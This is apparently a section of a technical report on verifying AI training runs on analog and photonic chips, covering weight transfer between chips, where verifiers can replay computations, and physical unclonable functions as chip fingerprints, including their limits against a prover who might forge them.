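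The correction learned by training on one chip is unrelated to the flaws of other chips, so on those chips its square adds to the square of their flaws. If training removes 80 percent of the error on its own chip, the error on other chips is nine times as large as on that chip. The formula matched the team's simulations until the flaws became large.

### Accuracy after moving the weights

Most published figures for such transfers come from simulations. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a digit classifier whose last layer was a simulated 64 × 64 mesh of interferometers. It reached 92.3 percent accuracy on the chip used for training and 58.6 percent on other chips. Weights trained on an ideal chip, without compensating for any chip's flaws, reached 69.1 percent on a flawed one.

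One remedy, sharpness-aware training, looks for settings where the loss stays low even if the settings change slightly. At each step, it shifts the settings in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original settings. With this method, accuracy on other chips rose to 95.2 percent.

Bashir and colleagues trained on the average loss across simulated chips, drawing new flaws for the chips at every step. At the largest variation they tested, a banknote classifier trained on one chip was at least 99.9 percent accurate on that chip and 67.9 percent accurate on others. Training on the average raised accuracy on other chips to 93.7 percent. Developers could also retrain the network on each chip. *The Reciprocal tau-Cell* reports that, in circuit simulations, the four worst copies of a network rose from 53–63 percent accuracy to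 88–96 percent after further training on their own circuits. Retraining helps a customer who wants a working chip, but it changes the weights that a verifier wants to check.

Trained networks transfer between chips better on some hardware. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training*, trained a digit classifier on a chip of memristors (resistive memory cells), keeping the master weights in digital memory. When they simulated transferring this network and two larger ones to new chips, accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. However, the simulated chips differed only in their write errors, not in lasting flaws such as converter gain errors. *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters* (2026) reports running the same trained parameters, without adjustment, on three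 quite different physical systems.

*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) describes testing one network on five physical chips, ten times on each. Accuracy varied slightly between chips, and its standard deviation across repeats on the same chip was below 0.14 percent. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) reports moving learning settings, rather than weights, among three neuromorphic chips. The chips then learned to play a simple game about equally well.

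Two chips can reach similar accuracy while performing different computations, just as repeated training runs can. In Bashir and colleagues' classifier, accuracy often stayed high even when the match between the real and designed optical circuits fell far below its starting value of about 99 percent.

### Where to replay a segment

The verifier can rerun a segment on the original chip, on its own chip of the same design, or in a digital simulator. The table shows the typical difference between a recorded product and its replay for each option. It assumes 1 percent fresh noise per product, lasting flaws of 3 percent on each chip (1 percent after correction), and a simulator whose predictions are off by 1 percent. The last column adds 1 percent drift for each physical chip involved.

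| Replay on | Without drift | With drift |
|---|---|---|
| Original chip | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Another chip, uncorrected | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Another chip, corrected | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Simulator of the original chip | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Re-executing on the original chip cancels its lasting flaws, because they affect both runs. But the prover would have to take the chip out of service and give the verifier control of it, and a segment of a large run may involve thousands of chips. Drift since the run, such as a change in temperature, doesn't cancel. When Xu and colleagues varied the temperature of a microring chip between 21 and 23 °C, a conventionally trained classifier's accuracy fell from 80 percent to as low as 7 percent. If the weights are in analog devices, later training has also overwritten them, and restoring them adds write noise. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*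 (2026) suggests that some arrays could at least hold a finished model until an inspection.

A verifier's own chip is easier to trust because the prover has never handled it. But the two chips drift separately, so the verifier has to keep measuring both. The verifier should also avoid copying the prover's heater currents or voltages. *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (Vadlamani, Englund and Hamerly, 2022) proposes sharing the matrix instead and letting each chip use whatever settings produce it.

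This works only if both chips can produce the matrix. Imperfect couplers limit the angles *θ* that an interferometer can imitate exactly. If every coupler's error is at most *ε*, all such interferometers can imitate the angles

4*ε* ≤ *θ* ≤ π − 4*ε*

For *ε* = 0.02 radians, about a 2 percent deviation from an equal split, the range is 4.6 to 175.4 degrees. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore train a simulated mesh that has the worst allowed flaws and so can use only these angles. Any better mesh can then reproduce the trained matrices exactly, apart from noise and calibration errors. The prover must choose this method before training starts.

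A simulator needs no analog hardware, but somebody has to calibrate it for each chip the verifier might check, and drift makes the calibration out of date, sometimes within an hour. The simulator's advantage in the table also depends on the assumed model error. The digital twin of a silicon mesh described earlier had errors about nine times its chip's noise. Errors that large would raise the simulator's figure to 9.1 percent, worse than an uncorrected second chip. Where accurate models exist, a verifier could use them for routine checks and ask for the original chip only in a dispute. It would then have to make sure the prover hands over the right chip.

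### Physical unclonable functions

A physical unclonable function (PUF) identifies a chip by manufacturing differences that are hard to copy. The verifier sends a challenge, such as a list of memory cells to compare, and the chip responds with a string of bits that depends on those differences. The verifier collects some responses while it trusts the chip. Later it repeats the challenges and counts how many bits have changed.

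Uniqueness and reliability measure how well chip-to-chip variation works as a fingerprint. Uniqueness is the average share of response bits that differ when two chips receive the same challenge, ideally 50 percent. Reliability is the share that stay the same when one chip receives the same challenge again. *Memristor-based PUF for lightweight cryptographic randomness* reports that the 128-bit responses of 100 physical unclonable functions (PUFs) differed by about 63 bits on average, close to the ideal of 64.

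Suppose a chip returns 128 bits, each with a 5 percent chance of changing between readings, and bits from different chips differ half the time. If all bits are independent, the right chip differs from its stored response by 6.4 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A wrong chip differs by 64 bits, with a standard deviation of 5.7. The verifier accepts up to 25 differences:

- The right chip exceeds this limit about once in a billion tries (a false reject).
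- A wrong chip stays within it about once in a trillion tries (a false match).

A false match is unlikely even across a large fleet. Among 100,000 chips, the expected number of confusable pairs is about 0.005, which is 5 billion pairs multiplied by a 10⁻¹² chance that any given pair is confusable.

The false-reject rate depends strongly on the chip's reliability. *A Survey on Physical Unclonable Function (PUF)-based Security Solutions* (2019) gives error rates of 5 to 20 percent for memories in which many cells lie close to the threshold between 0 and 1. At 20 percent, the verifier in the example would reject the right chip about half the time. Combining ten responses would fix this. The right chip would then differ by 256 bits on average and a wrong one by 640. A limit of 430 is more than 11 standard deviations from both averages.

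### Fingerprints in AI hardware

The most relevant PUFs use the same arrays that do the computing. In *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) used commercial flash chips. A weak erase pulse clears some cells and leaves others programmed, depending on small differences in how the factory doped the silicon. The resulting patterns had a uniqueness of 48.7 percent.

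The team then used such a pattern as a fixed layer in a neural network, which they modeled from the measured cells. Ordinary backpropagation can't pass through this layer, so they trained the other layers with Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, which adjusts each layer separately using only forward passes. Accuracy collapsed when they substituted another chip's pattern. They tied the network to one chip deliberately, to stop thieves from copying it.

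In *Unified In‐Memory Hardware Security Enabled by an Entropy Landscape*, Park and Kim (2026) built a physical unclonable function, a random number generator and analog multiplication into one 32 × 32 memristor array. Lasting differences between cells supply the fingerprint, and noise in the same cells supplies the random numbers. The array uses multiplication to encrypt data, not to run a neural network. In *A Physical Unclonable Function with Redox-based Nanoionic Resistive Memory*, Kim, Ahmed and colleagues (2016) found a uniqueness of 49.85 percent and a reliability of 98.67 percent for another resistive memory, partly by experiment and partly by simulation.

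Phase-change memory can also supply a fingerprint. *Ultrafast Near‐Ideal Phase‐Change Memristive Physical Unclonable Functions Driven by Amorphous State Variations* (Go, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes one based on random differences between cells in their glassy state.

Some of the earliest PUFs were optical. A laser shone through a token full of tiny scattering particles. The angle of the beam was the challenge, and the resulting speckle pattern was the response. *Self-Rectifying Memristors for Beyond-CMOS Computing* mentions silicon-photonic PUFs for authenticating optical links. Apparently no one has published measurements of a PUF inside a working photonic AI processor. The phase offsets that engineers already measure when they calibrate a mesh might serve as a PUF.

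### Aging, temperature and reprogramming

A fingerprint must stay stable for as long as the verifier needs it. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) warns that unstable readings and gradual loss of stored states could make identities based on resistive memory unreliable.

Comparing pairs of cells removes much of the effect of temperature. Suppose two cells have conductances of 5.0 and 5.2 microsiemens, and each cell's bit is 1 if its conductance exceeds 5.1. If warming raises both conductances by 2.6 percent, they reach 5.13 and 5.34, and the first cell's bit flips from 0 to 1. If a single bit instead records which cell conducts better, it stays the same. *Halide perovskite memristors as flexible and reconfigurable physical unclonable functions* describes a PUF that pairs cells this way and writes them only once to avoid wearing them out.

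Another problem is that reprogramming can change a chip's fingerprint. In *Tunable stochastic memristors for energy-efficient encryption and computing*, researchers reconfigured small arrays to produce new fingerprints, which differed from each other by 50.6 percent on average. An owner could use this to replace a compromised identity, but a prover could also use it to make an inspected chip look like a new one. A verifier therefore needs a fingerprint that the owner can't rewrite. In the flash chips of Park, Koo and colleagues, programming every cell hides the pattern, but another weak erase restores it because the doping stays the same.

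*Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025) takes its fingerprint from cells that have never gone through forming, the first high-voltage step that makes a resistive cell switchable. The paper reports good results on seven chips and suggests putting such a physical unclonable function (PUF) in an unused part of a neural-network memory. The prover would have to leave those cells unformed, because forming them for use as weights would destroy the fingerprint.

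A verifier that only compares responses can tolerate some wrong bits, but a chip that uses its response as a secret key for signing records needs every bit to be right, because one wrong bit gives an unrelated signature. If each bit has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a 128-bit key comes out correctly only 0.14 percent of the time. Taking a majority vote of 11 cells for each bit reduces failures to about one in 1,350 attempts. The chip also has to store which cells originally disagreed with the key bit, so that it can flip their values before the vote. *Hardware Security Primitives using Passive RRAM Crossbar Array* (2022) notes that a more reliable PUF needs less of this correction.

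### Public PUFs and SIMPL systems

An ordinary PUF is secure only while nobody else can predict its responses. Nathan Beckmann and Miodrag Potkonjak proposed public PUFs in 2009, and Ulrich Rührmair proposed the closely related SIMPL ("simulation possible, but laborious") systems the same year. The manufacturer of such a device publishes a complete model of it, so anyone can compute the right response, but much more slowly than the device produces it. The verifier checks both the response and how long it took.

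Suppose each response determines the next challenge, so that a simulator can't work on several in parallel. The device finishes a chain of such challenges in 1 millisecond, and the fastest simulator takes 100. A verifier in the same building could require an answer within 10 milliseconds and check it later with its own slow simulation. For a verifier on another continent, a network delay of 100 milliseconds would make the device and the simulator hard to tell apart. A chain a thousand times longer would take 1 second on the device and 100 seconds in simulation, a difference the verifier could easily detect at any distance.

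Analog noise limits how long the chain can be. If one response in a million is wrong, a chain of a million responses has a 37 percent chance of ending correctly. The device therefore has to correct errors at every link, which takes time and reduces its speed advantage.

The analog core of an AI chip is probably a poor candidate for a public PUF. A public PUF needs physics that is hard to simulate, but designers want an analog core to behave as much like simple arithmetic as possible. At its top speed, the chip by Le Gallo and colleagues takes about 133 nanoseconds per matrix-vector product on a 256 × 256 tile. A purpose-built digital circuit could do the same 65,536 multiplications in parallel, including the effects of the tile's known flaws, in a similar time.

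### Good models make good forgeries

This creates a conflict between checking a computation and identifying the chip that did it. A chi-square test on a million weights may require knowing the chip's noise to within 0.2 percent. An imitator needs to predict only 80 percent of the bits to pass as the chip half the time in the 128-bit example. If a PUF's responses come from the same flaws that the noise model describes, anyone with a model good enough for verification can probably forge those responses.

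The most likely forger is the prover, so keeping the model secret from outsiders doesn't prevent forgery. Security engineers usually worry about a thief with brief access to a device, but a prover owns its chips and can measure them for years. It could fit its own model and use it to make a forged conversion log show the right chip's flaws.

The PUF could use separate cells that the noise model leaves out. The chip could also hash each response before releasing it, which *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* describes as a way to stop outsiders from building a model from leaked responses. This works against the prover only if the prover can't read the cells directly, so the verifier again has to rely on tamper resistance. Separate cells also identify the chip without giving evidence about its analog core.

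### What a fingerprint proves

A matching response shows that a particular chip, or a good imitation of it, answered the challenge. A verifier can use this to avoid counting one chip twice, to apply the right noise model, and to confirm that a chip set aside for replay is the original. If the verifier doesn't also limit the response time, the prover can forward the challenge to another building, so a match doesn't show where the chip is.

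The response also doesn't show what the chip computed earlier. A prover could train a forbidden model on the chip and still pass every identity check. To link the fingerprint to the work, the chip could use its PUF to derive a key and sign its conversion log with that key. The signature would then tie the log to that chip, as long as the signing circuit works as specified and the key never leaves the chip.
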